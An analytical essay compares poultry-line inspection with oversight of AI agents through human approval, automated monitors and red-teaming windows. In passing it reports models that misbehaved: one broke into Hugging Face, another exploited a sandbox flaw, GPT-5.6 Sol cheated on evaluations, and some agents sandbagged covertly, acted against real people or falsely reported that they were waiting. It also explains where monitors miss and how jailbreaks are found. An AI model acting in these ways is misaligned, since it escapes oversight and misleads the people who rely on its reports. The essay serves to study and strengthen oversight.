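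Reviewers may approve requests without thinking because they have too many to review (saturation) or because they have already seen too many harmless ones (habituation). These problems need different remedies. A saturated reviewer should recover when the number of requests falls, but a habituated one may still approve the next request without reading it, even on a quiet day. Anthropic's testers did badly before they had seen many requests, which is hard to explain by saturation. Cutting the number of requests might have helped them only a little.

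### A reviewer who can remove the gate

A developer asked to approve an AI agent's actions is in some ways like the inspector at the end of a poultry line. Rules or a classifier have already handled the clear cases, as the plant's sorters do, and almost everything that remains is sound.

A chicken leaves the inspector's view after a third of a second whether or not the inspector is ready, but an agent that needs manual approval waits for the reviewer. Nobody forced Anthropic's testers to answer quickly, and they still missed most of the planted commands. The slaughter-line evidence on time per item is therefore a poor guide to how well a developer with one agent and no deadline reviews the agent's actions. It becomes more relevant when one person supervises many agents at once, because every minute spent on one request keeps the other agents waiting.

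After an AI agent has performed well, a developer can exempt its later actions from review with one click, and many do, whereas a poultry inspector cannot skip a flock because the last fifty were healthy. An overloaded reviewer can therefore check a smaller share of the agent's actions, as well as miss more of the problems in those they check.

The two reviewers also have different incentives. The government pays the poultry inspector, who gains nothing when the line runs faster. The developer wants the agent to finish, and so is more like the sorters, who work for the plant. But unlike the sorters, a developer whose own files are at risk suffers the consequences of a bad approval. The developer has less reason to be careful when the data belongs to customers or the command affects a system that other teams depend on.

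A poultry inspector can see that a bird is soiled, but a reviewer may not be able to tell a dangerous command from a routine one. Anthropic gives the example of a command that uploads code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private store but a leak if it goes to a public destination. The two requests can look nearly the same, so a reviewer who reads every word may still approve the leak.

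Finally, inspectors on faster lines keep practising their skill because they see more birds, but developers who hand their programming to agents get less practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI wears down the critical thinking and expertise that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper that draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect on people who supervise coding agents is uncertain. One user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were getting rusty. If that is common, the gap in detection between advanced programmers and beginners in the experiment, 57 percent against 17 percent, gives a rough idea of how far detection could fall.

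## Automated monitors and the alerts they send to people

An automated monitor can read everything that a large company's AI agents do, which no team of people could. It goes over every item before a human reviewer does, much as a poultry plant's sorters check the birds before the inspector does.

A bird that the sorters wrongly pass still goes to the inspector. An automated monitor, however, sends people only the actions it scores as suspicious, so nobody looks at a harmful action that gets a low score.

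### From the log to the response

The agent's software logs each action. The monitor reads the log, scores the action, and sends an alert if the score is above a set threshold. A person reads the alert and decides whether the action was harmful. If it was, someone has to stop the agent, repair the damage or change whatever led to it. Higher throughput can cause problems at each of these steps.

As more teams start using agents, gaps tend to open in the log because some teams run agents through tools that the logging system doesn't cover. The computing power needed for scoring grows in proportion to traffic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's newest monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing a model needs. Its classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a short piece of text that the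 model reads or writes. A company can buy computing faster than it can train reviewers, but the expense gives it a reason to leave models it considers harmless unmonitored.

If traffic doubles and the threshold stays the same, the alerts double too, and the staff have to hurry or fall behind. The company can raise the threshold to keep the number of alerts level, but then a larger share of the harmful actions triggers no alert.

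OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 more actions in that time, so the alert can help stop a long attack partway through but can't prevent harm done in one action, such as a deletion.

To reduce the load on its staff, OpenAI runs several automated checks in sequence. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. The fastest check can run on everything, and the slower ones only on what earlier layers pass on. But each layer can miss a real case. If every layer passed on 95 percent of the harmful actions it received, about 81 percent would reach people.

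An alert is also useless if it doesn't lead to an effective response. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 72 percent of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of all the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample leaves out any run that succeeded because of a flag, so it can't show how often flags work in general.

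### Nine harmful actions in a thousand alerts

In an invented company, agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The monitor flags 90 percent of the harmful actions and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. Each day it produces

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

The monitor classifies 99.9 percent of actions correctly, but fewer than one in 100 of its alerts is real. Reading all 1,009 alerts at five minutes each takes 84 hours, a full day's work for 11 people.

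If the staff have time for only 100 alerts and pick them at random, they see about 0.9 harmful actions a day. The whole process therefore has a sensitivity of 9 percent, even though the monitor's own sensitivity is 90 percent. The other 909 alerts go unread or join a backlog that grows by the same number the next day.

Reading the highest-scoring alerts first is much better. The gain depends on how far apart the scores of harmful and harmless actions are. In the bell-curve model used earlier for human reviewers, this monitor has a D of about 4.4. Raising its threshold from 3.09 to 3.74 cuts the alerts to 100, about seven of which are real.

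| What the staff read each day | Harmful actions they see, out of 10 | With ten times the traffic, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions picked at random | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 alerts picked at random | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The 100 alerts with the highest scores | 7.4 | 48 |
| Every alert | 9 | 90 |

The last column assumes that traffic grows tenfold and the staff still read 100 alerts. The number of harmful actions that nobody sees rises from about 3 a day to 52. Yet the staff's work seems to be improving, because nearly half of the alerts they read are real, up from 7 percent.

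Ranking may help less with real traffic, because bell curves often describe extreme scores poorly. A company's own security team, for example, does many things that look exactly like an attack, and its work could fill the top of the list every day. Ranking a whole day's alerts also means waiting for the day to end. A live system needs a threshold set in advance, so on some days it sends more alerts than the staff can read.

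The company can also set different thresholds for different actions. If 900,000 of the actions only read ordinary files, and all ten harmful ones are among the remaining 100,000, then monitoring only those 100,000 produces about 109 alerts, or nine hours of reading, and still flags nine of the ten. It is hard to decide which actions to leave unmonitored, since reading a file of passwords can be the first step of a theft.

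Reviewers may also miss less on a shorter list, because a larger share of its alerts is real. Wolfe's observers missed 30 percent of targets when one picture in a hundred contained a target, and 16 percent when one in ten did. At those rates, reviewers would find 6.3 harmful actions a day by reading every alert and 6.2 by reading only the top 100, in about a tenth of the time. Searching laboratory pictures is a rough guide to reading alerts at best, but Turan's model of a tiring reviewer supports the same conclusion.

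### Published figures on real traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use, the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Over five months, the monitor had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of transcripts. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to read carefully. The monitor reviewed sessions after they had ended and passed only the problematic ones to staff, which OpenAI says also protects its employees' privacy.

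A low number of alerts could mean that the agents behaved well, that the alert threshold was high or that the monitor missed a lot.

Besides closing individual alerts, the staff in one case found that an instruction written for the agent had encouraged the bad behaviour, and they rewrote the instruction. Similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop. A fix like this is more useful than a correct verdict on one transcript because it also reduces future alerts.

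In March OpenAI estimated that less than 0.1 percent of this coding traffic was outside the monitor's reach, mostly from unusual or local setups. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports a later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that 99.2 percent of internal traffic from the coding agent Codex was eligible for monitoring, but only 75 to 94 percent of the agent traffic that OpenAI's stronger models generated through another internal channel. A monitor that covered three-quarters of the traffic and detected 90 percent of the harmful actions in it would flag at most 68 percent of all harmful actions, if these were spread evenly across the traffic.

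Automated monitors may not be spread evenly. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026. According to Constantin, the model was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The Canadian food agency made a similar mistake with Joriki's drinks plant. OpenAI has since required monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Since 7 August it has also monitored all tool use by its Astra model.

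The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, adopted live monitoring after agents in one of its tests of hacking skills took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and committed to monitoring them as they ran. By 1 October the monitoring was in place and AISI was able to resume most of its testing.

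OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which false alarms were a larger problem. AI models searched agents' logs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. They caught about 98 percent of it but missed some subtle cases. They also caught 71 to 81 percent of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but the researchers had created all of those cases for the test. Reviewers would have had to handle three false alarms for every two real catches.

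Two real cases in every five alerts is a far better ratio than the invented company's, but it depends on how common misbehaviour was in the logs. If misbehaviour were a hundred times rarer, the same monitor would raise at least 150 false alarms for each real case.

### Longer transcripts

Fatigue doesn't affect an automated monitor, but longer transcripts make it more likely to raise a false alarm. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per action, a run of 50 harmless actions has a 5 percent chance of triggering at least one alert. For a run of 1,000 actions, the chance is 63 percent. To bring that back down to 5 percent, the company has to raise the alert threshold. With the same bell curves, this reduces the monitor's sensitivity to a single harmful action from 90 percent to 68 percent. If an agent does harm in several steps, the monitor has several chances to catch it, which can make up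 for the loss unless it misses every step for the same reason.

Scoring each run as a whole stops the false alarms from adding up in this way, but the monitor then has to connect events that are far apart. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically entered 18 percent of the way through, and the typical gap before it became visible was two-thirds of the run. If a monitor reads a transcript in pieces, the piece containing the symptom could easily leave out the cause.

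One of their examples comes from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. The agent gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A monitor that scored these turns one at a time would have flagged none of them.

An AI model annotated 95 failed runs to find where each went wrong. It had the whole transcript and was told that the run had failed, but it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them. Wang and colleagues left out seven transcripts longer than 200,000 characters because, they said, neither people nor models read that much in one pass. Many current models accept several times as much text at once, but they may still overlook one odd line in it.

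### The same mistake every time

Automated monitors largely solve the throughput problem for the first reading of the log. If traffic doubles, the company can run twice as many copies, and because fatigue and habituation don't affect them, the last action of the day gets the same scrutiny as the first. But the copies are identical, so they all make the same mistakes.

Two monitors with 90 percent sensitivity can differ in how reliably they catch repeated harmful actions. If a monitor has an independent one in ten chance of missing each action, an agent that repeats the action five times has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping notice altogether. Another monitor might always detect nine kinds of harm but never a tenth, so an agent that does the tenth kind would escape notice no matter how often it repeated the action.

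Adding another monitor helps only as far as its misses differ from those of the first. If each misses a share m of the harmful actions, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of problems (m = 10 percent) and their misses are independent, both miss the same problem 1 percent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 percent. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor catches nothing that the first one misses.

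In practice, AI agents and their monitors could often fail together. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that such monitors are now the main oversight of agents working inside these companies. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one leading AI agent monitoring another as typical. If the agent and the monitor come from the same training, the monitor may share the misunderstanding that led the agent to act. But the monitor has different instructions and a different task, so shared training doesn't prove that the two will fail together. Human reviewers also share blind spots, as the Finnish inspectors did when they couldn't see into the birds' body cavities.

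Two detectors that work on different principles are less likely to fail at the same time. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that it was impossible to solve. The model it was testing wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems, and this set off a security alert there. A network alarm responds to the connection itself, so it can go off even when the agent's transcript looks innocent.

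### Checking the monitor

Someone also has to find out what the monitor misses, but reading more transcripts is impractical when harm is rare. In the invented company, the monitor misses one harmful action a day among nearly a million unflagged ones. Staff would have to read about three million unflagged actions for a 95 percent chance of including a missed one, which would take 82 years at 100 a day.

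Developers test monitors on cases where they already know the answer. OpenAI lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic. To test a monitor that counts cheating in its evaluations, AISI used cheating attempts that its staff had identified by hand. It had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. This kind of test probably overstates the share of cheating the monitor catches, since it includes only cheating that people had noticed.

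The results can also go out of date, which isn't a problem in poultry inspection because sick birds don't become harder to recognise with each new flock. Monitors commonly read both an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting, so they become less sensitive if that reasoning reveals less. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

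monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and deserve trust. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a pilot of this with OpenAI and so has an interest in the idea, but a company that builds both the agent and the monitor has a stronger interest in a good result.

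### Full coverage or careful sampling

Some alerts don't need a person, because a monitor that scores actions before they happen can block them itself, as Anthropic's classifier does in Claude Code. In the invented company, automatic blocking would stop nine of the ten harmful actions but would also wrongly block about 1,000 others. Many of those mistakes would delay an agent by only a few seconds, while an alert would take five minutes of a person's time. Automatic blocking is weakest against an agent that keeps trying. If each new attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of getting through, an agent that made ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, so somebody still has to look into repeated blocks.

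Where people do read alerts, even a mediocre monitor gives them a better use of their time than a random sample. When harm is rare and most alerts are false, the share of alerts that are real is roughly

prevalence × sensitivity / false alarm rate

In a random sample, the share of harmful actions equals their prevalence. The monitor therefore raises the odds that an action reviewers read is harmful by a factor of about 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. A much worse monitor, with a sensitivity of 20 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, would still raise those odds twentyfold. People who read actions at random would have to read about 89,000 a day to see as many harmful ones as they find in 100 unranked alerts, and reading more carefully could not plausibly make up the difference.

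If the monitor can't recognise a fault, its alerts may contain fewer cases of it than the same number of random transcripts, because the monitor may flag transcripts with the fault less often than it flags harmless ones. OpenAI's November 2026 report on covert underperformance in safety research found that the company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. If a fault like this affected one transcript in 100, people who read 100 random transcripts a day would see about one case daily and have a chance to recognise it, while people who read only the monitor's alerts might not see a case for months.

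## Red-teaming AI models in shorter testing windows

A poultry inspector checks each of thousands of birds for a few possible faults, whereas red-teamers search a single model for an unknown number of faults before the company releases it. Every user gets the same model, so a fault the testers miss reaches everyone at once.

Throughput in red-teaming is the number of models that need testing each year, but a model with many new abilities takes more work to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that it sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, a fault that a text-only model could not have.

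Each release may now need more hours of expert review. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for those two models, points out that new models keep getting top marks on the company's formal tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic therefore relies more on red-teaming, trials and expert judgement.

### What testers lose with half the hours

The search formula gives the chance of finding one fault in a given time. Adding up those chances gives the number of different faults that testers can expect to find in H hours:

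expected number found = sum over all faults of (1 − exp(−H/T))

Each fault has its own mean search time T. The table applies this to an invented model with 60 faults.

| Faults | Mean search time | Number present | Found in 200 hours | Found in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 10 hours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder | 100 hours | 20 | 17.3 | 12.6 |
| Rare or subtle | 1,000 hours | 20 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
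| All | | 60 | 40.9 | 34.5 |

Testers given half the hours find 16 percent fewer faults. They still catch all the obvious faults they would have found with the full hours, but they miss nearly half of the rare ones they would have found. Even with the full hours, they miss most of the rare faults.

How quickly the curve flattens also depends on the tester. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the search for software flaws with a power law, in which the number found per hour after t hours is proportional to t^(−α). A small α describes a creative tester who keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones are gone. For α below 1, halving the testing time reduces the total found to 0.5^(1 − α) of what it would have been. That is 87 percent if α is 0.8 and 71 percent if α is 0.5, so a shorter window loses a larger share of the flaws a creative tester would find.

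Evidence from ordinary software is mixed. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) describes a study covering 7.5 years of the OpenBSD operating system, in which people reported flaws in the original code less often over time, though half of those flaws survived for at least 2.6 years. An analysis of two web servers found flaws were discovered at a roughly constant rate. If the rate is constant, halving the testing hours would halve the findings. Both studies cover years of public scrutiny, so they are only a loose guide to a few weeks of testing on a model.

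### Failures per tester

Public competitions provide the largest counts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) each report on a contest in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 400 days of attempts on a training site with 30 puzzles, each built around a language model.

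| Source | Testers | Attempts | Successes | Successes per tester | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 31 | 29 |
| *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 19 | 31 |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 214,271 | 4,214 | 2.5 | 51 |

The averages don't show how much people differed. On the training site, the typical user made 18 attempts, the busiest made 37,698, and 41 percent never solved a puzzle.

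These are also counts of successful attacks, not distinct faults, so a hundred people who exploit the same weakness add a hundred to the total. In the first contest, ten tries were enough to make most models break nearly every rule the organisers had chosen, so a longer window would have revealed little more about those rules.

Time to the first failure is a more useful measure for planning a testing window. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which get a model past its safety rules on many kinds of prohibited request. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they have found one in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.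 In *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI red-teamer says some companies' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

Better safeguards make a short testing window less informative. If a jailbreak takes ten minutes to find on average, a tester with 40 hours is almost certain to find it, even if better safeguards make it take 40 times as long. After another fortyfold improvement, the average would be about 267 hours and the same tester would have only a 14 percent chance of finding it, so the test would probably come back clean even though the jailbreak existed.

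Anthropic's Fable 5 may be approaching that point. Puresource News reports that participants in a bug bounty programme, which pays people for the faults they find, spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a rate as high as one discovery per 333 hours of similar effort. Two thousand members of the public would reach 333 hours by trying for ten minutes each, though most would be less skilled.

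### How long outside testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing, as *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) recounts. Testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

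The contrast is real but probably overstated. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, while METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had three weeks to test o3. These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled from public documents with an AI model's help and then spot-checked. The table draws on that list, except for the last row, which comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.

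| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
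| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | four private firms | over a month |

METR mostly measures what a model can do, while the four firms tried to get past its safeguards. Companies don't disclose every testing window. Still, the windows in the table don't shrink consistently. METR's grew during 2025, AISI's time with Claude models fell to three days, and the most recent window is the longest.

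Most of these windows are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. However, GPT-5.6's testers had that long, and METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers given one to three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses. These testers rely on existing tools because they have no time to design tests for the particular model or rerun tests that failed. Apollo Research expected the experiments it needed for Claude Opus 4.6 to take a long time, so it declined to give any formal assessment of the model.

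Sometimes outside testers get no time with a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing. Another outside partner did test the model and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

More testing time doesn't solve every problem. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's strongest model, it tried to estimate the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would take. Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It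 also warned that testers need deep access to the company's internal systems to check whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, and traditional pre-release testing doesn't include that access.

Access can also shrink during a longer project. Apollo's pilot inside OpenAI was supposed to last four months, but Apollo says OpenAI narrowed it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to reach a definitive finding.

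No public study appears to have varied the testing window and measured what testers missed. Charnock and colleagues base their argument on how evaluators work. The nearest thing to a measurement is an anecdote. *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, The Digital Speaker's short summary of the Financial Times report, mentions that testers took two months to uncover some of GPT-4's dangers.

Companies could produce better evidence from records they probably have. A log of the hour at which testers first found each distinct fault would show which faults they would have missed had testing stopped halfway. Companies could also estimate how many faults remain by having two teams test the same model separately. If one team finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, the model has roughly 30 × 20 / 10 = 60 faults, of which the teams have found 40. The true number would probably be higher, because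 both teams tend to find the faults that are easiest to find.

### A new model every eight weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and started rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It released versions 5.1 to 5.6 in between, for an average of one new version every eight weeks. Anthropic kept a similar pace over the winter, releasing Claude Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. R&D World noted that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 came only two weeks after Anthropic's 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

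An outside team that spent the EU's 20 business days on every version from one such developer would be busy half the time. It could cover two developers if their releases never overlapped, but it could not cover a third.

METR published nine model evaluation reports in 2025 and two in 2026 by late September, according to the list on its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The drop can't be attributed to overload alone, because METR has also moved to a different kind of review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month, regardless of release dates.

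### What the companies reply

Much of the red-teaming work falls outside the testing window before release. GPT-4o's red-teamers began on early snapshots about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI notes that the firms that tested GPT-5.6 had worked on many earlier launches and didn't have to start from scratch. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the company reran jailbreaks found in previous testing, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports weeks of testing on the model's hacking abilities.

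This experience shortens the search for faults that a new model shares with an old one. It helps much less with faults that come from new abilities, and rerunning old attacks can't find those at all. Starting early also has a drawback, because the company may change the model after the testers finish. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a longer window leaves more time for such changes. annawang (2026) adds in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the problems of more capable models, such as those involving memory, long tasks or groups of agents, are harder to bring out in a short period.

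Testing also continues after release. OpenAI keeps automated attacks running on GPT-5.6 and has a team to respond to new jailbreaks. This works well for faults the company can fix before they cause much harm, but it can't undo help the model has already given to an attacker. A staged release reduces that risk. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Everyone else got it 13 days later.

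### Automated attackers

The companies handle volume mainly by having models do the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes human red-teaming as hard to scale because people need a lot of time to design and run each exercise. GPT-Red is a model that learned to attack by practising against other models, which learned to resist it at the same time. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email.

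OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on a copy of the arena from the 2026 competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, while the humans found one in 13 percent. GPT-Red is clearly better at this task, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the hours spent or the number of attempts for either side, so we can't tell how many hours of human work GPT-Red replaces.

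Mulla and colleagues found a smaller advantage for automation. Users solved 69.5 percent of the puzzles on which they used automation and 47.6 percent of those they attempted by hand, although manual solvers were about five times faster on some puzzles that reward creative reasoning. The researchers had to infer automation from the number of requests, labelling any session with more than 1,000 as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. This made persistent users more likely to count as automated, and persistence alone raises the chance of success.

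In both comparisons, someone had decided in advance what counted as a success. GPT-Red's training depends on this because it rewards only failures that the scenario defines. An automated attacker can try far more routes to a known kind of failure than people can, but testers had to notice GPT-4o imitating a user's voice before anyone could define that as a failure. GMagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that attacks using images or several turns of conversation still need people as well.

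Automated attackers have also tended to repeat themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* described earlier systems as reusing known strategies or inventing new ones that didn't work. This matters because, in the power-law model, the simplest automated tool stops finding flaws after a few months, while more creative searchers are still finding them ten years later. GPT-Red is better than those earlier systems, since one of its precursors discovered a new class of attack.

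GPT-5.6 is a rare case in which both machines and people attacked the same safeguards. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one chip for 80 years. The best jailbreak initially let the model complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with all safeguards on, but none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's testers nevertheless found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of their testing, often within hours, and they expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

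AISI could see how the safeguards had judged each attempt, which a real attacker can't, so an outsider would need more hours than AISI did. Even so, a vast automated search missed faults that skilled people could find quickly. Running the same automated methods for more GPU hours might not have found them, if those methods were searching the wrong places.

### Who deals with the findings

One person spending five minutes on each of the 62,000 successful attacks from the 2025 competition would need about three years to read them all. Automated attackers can produce far more. OpenAI avoids most of this reading by training new models directly on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it trained against that attacker, so the figure is weak evidence of how it would fare against a different one. The Decoder's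 *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that about 3.8 percent of a stronger set of injections still succeed.

People still have to confirm and fix findings that don't fit a known category, much as curl's security team does with genuine reports. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) predicts that cheap automated searches will shift software security's main problem from unknown flaws to known but unfixed ones.

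The fixes have to fit into the testing window too. OpenAI says that before it launched GPT-5.6, it dealt with everything the four private firms found, and it had more than a month to do so. If fixing and retesting a fault takes a week, a company with a two-week window can fix only what testers find in the first week. With a one-week window, it has to delay the release or ship the model with known faults.

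## Ways to keep detection up as volume grows

A company that can't test a model properly before its launch date can postpone the launch, just as the government can make a poultry plant slow down when birds go past too fast to inspect. Companies and regulators can also automate part of the checking, measure directly what reviewers miss, or hire more reviewers.

### Slowing the line to the inspector's pace

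Each plant has an inspector in charge, who supervises the other government inspectors. Under FSIS's 2026 chicken proposal, plants "must slow operations as directed by inspectors-in-charge". This official could order a slower pace at any point in the slaughter process after judging that the plant had lost process control. The other permitted reason is that the way birds are presented or the health of the flock prevents inspectors from examining each carcass adequately.

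Neither reason clearly covers healthy, properly hung birds that pass too fast for the inspector on duty. The agency's explanation of the proposal is broader and allows a slowdown whenever inspectors can't perform the legally required inspections. The proposed definition of maximum line speed might also help, because it is based on the time an inspector needs. But a plant manager who objected to a slowdown could cite the narrower list in the rule itself.

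FSIS cites inspectors' power to slow lines as one reason for dropping the conditions that plants had to meet to get a waiver, but the chicken proposal doesn't include how often inspectors have used it. In the pork proposal, FSIS notes that inspectors in charge document the slowdowns they order, so the agency should be able to publish the number for each line speed. A low number could mean that lines rarely run too fast or that inspectors rarely object when they do.

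The online inspectors who watch the birds can stop the line but can't slow it, under FSIS's directive to its staff, *New Poultry Inspection System* (2023). They must stop it for every carcass with visible faeces or signs of blood poisoning, and whenever they can't tell whether to condemn a bird. If they think the line is too fast, they notify the inspector in charge. The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026) states that inspectors can slow or stop any line, which is true of the inspection staff as a whole but not of online inspectors.

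Stopping the line costs the plant money. Suppose one bird in 1,000 is soiled, the line runs at 175 birds a minute, and the inspector spots half of the soiled birds and stops the line for each one. The line would stop about five times an hour. If each stop lasts 30 seconds, the plant loses enough time to process about 440 birds. An inspector who caught every soiled bird would double that loss, so the most careful inspectors may face the most pressure.

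In *USDA Seeks to Increase Meatpacking Line Speeds, Threatening Workers, Consumers*, Kelloway (2026) reports that a former inspector and a former supervisory veterinarian at high-speed pork plants both wrote in comments that plant employees confront and retaliate against inspectors who try to stop the line. Amanda Hitt of Vermont Law School's animal law institute adds that sometimes the inspector in charge is not at the plant or nobody has been given the role.

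Inspectors at the pilot pork plants made similar complaints a decade earlier. One of them, Joe Ferguson, said in an affidavit quoted by Digital Journal that inspectors could stop the line only for food safety, "and even then we get yelled at". He recalled that before the pilot he had stopped the line for bile, hair and toenails (Food Safety News, 2015).

Company sorters have even less protection than federal inspectors. GAP, a group that represents whistleblowers, argues in *Inspectors Warn Against USDA's High-Speed Hog Inspection Program* that sorters can't safely stop a line because they lack the legal safeguards of federal staff. These accounts come from a few people and from groups that oppose faster lines, so they don't show how common the pressure is.

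### A daily limit for each reader

With a fixed limit on workload, no inspector has to confront a plant manager. The United States sets such a limit for cytology screeners, who examine slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer. In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported that some laboratories were pushing screeners to read far too many slides. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and federal rules now allow each screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

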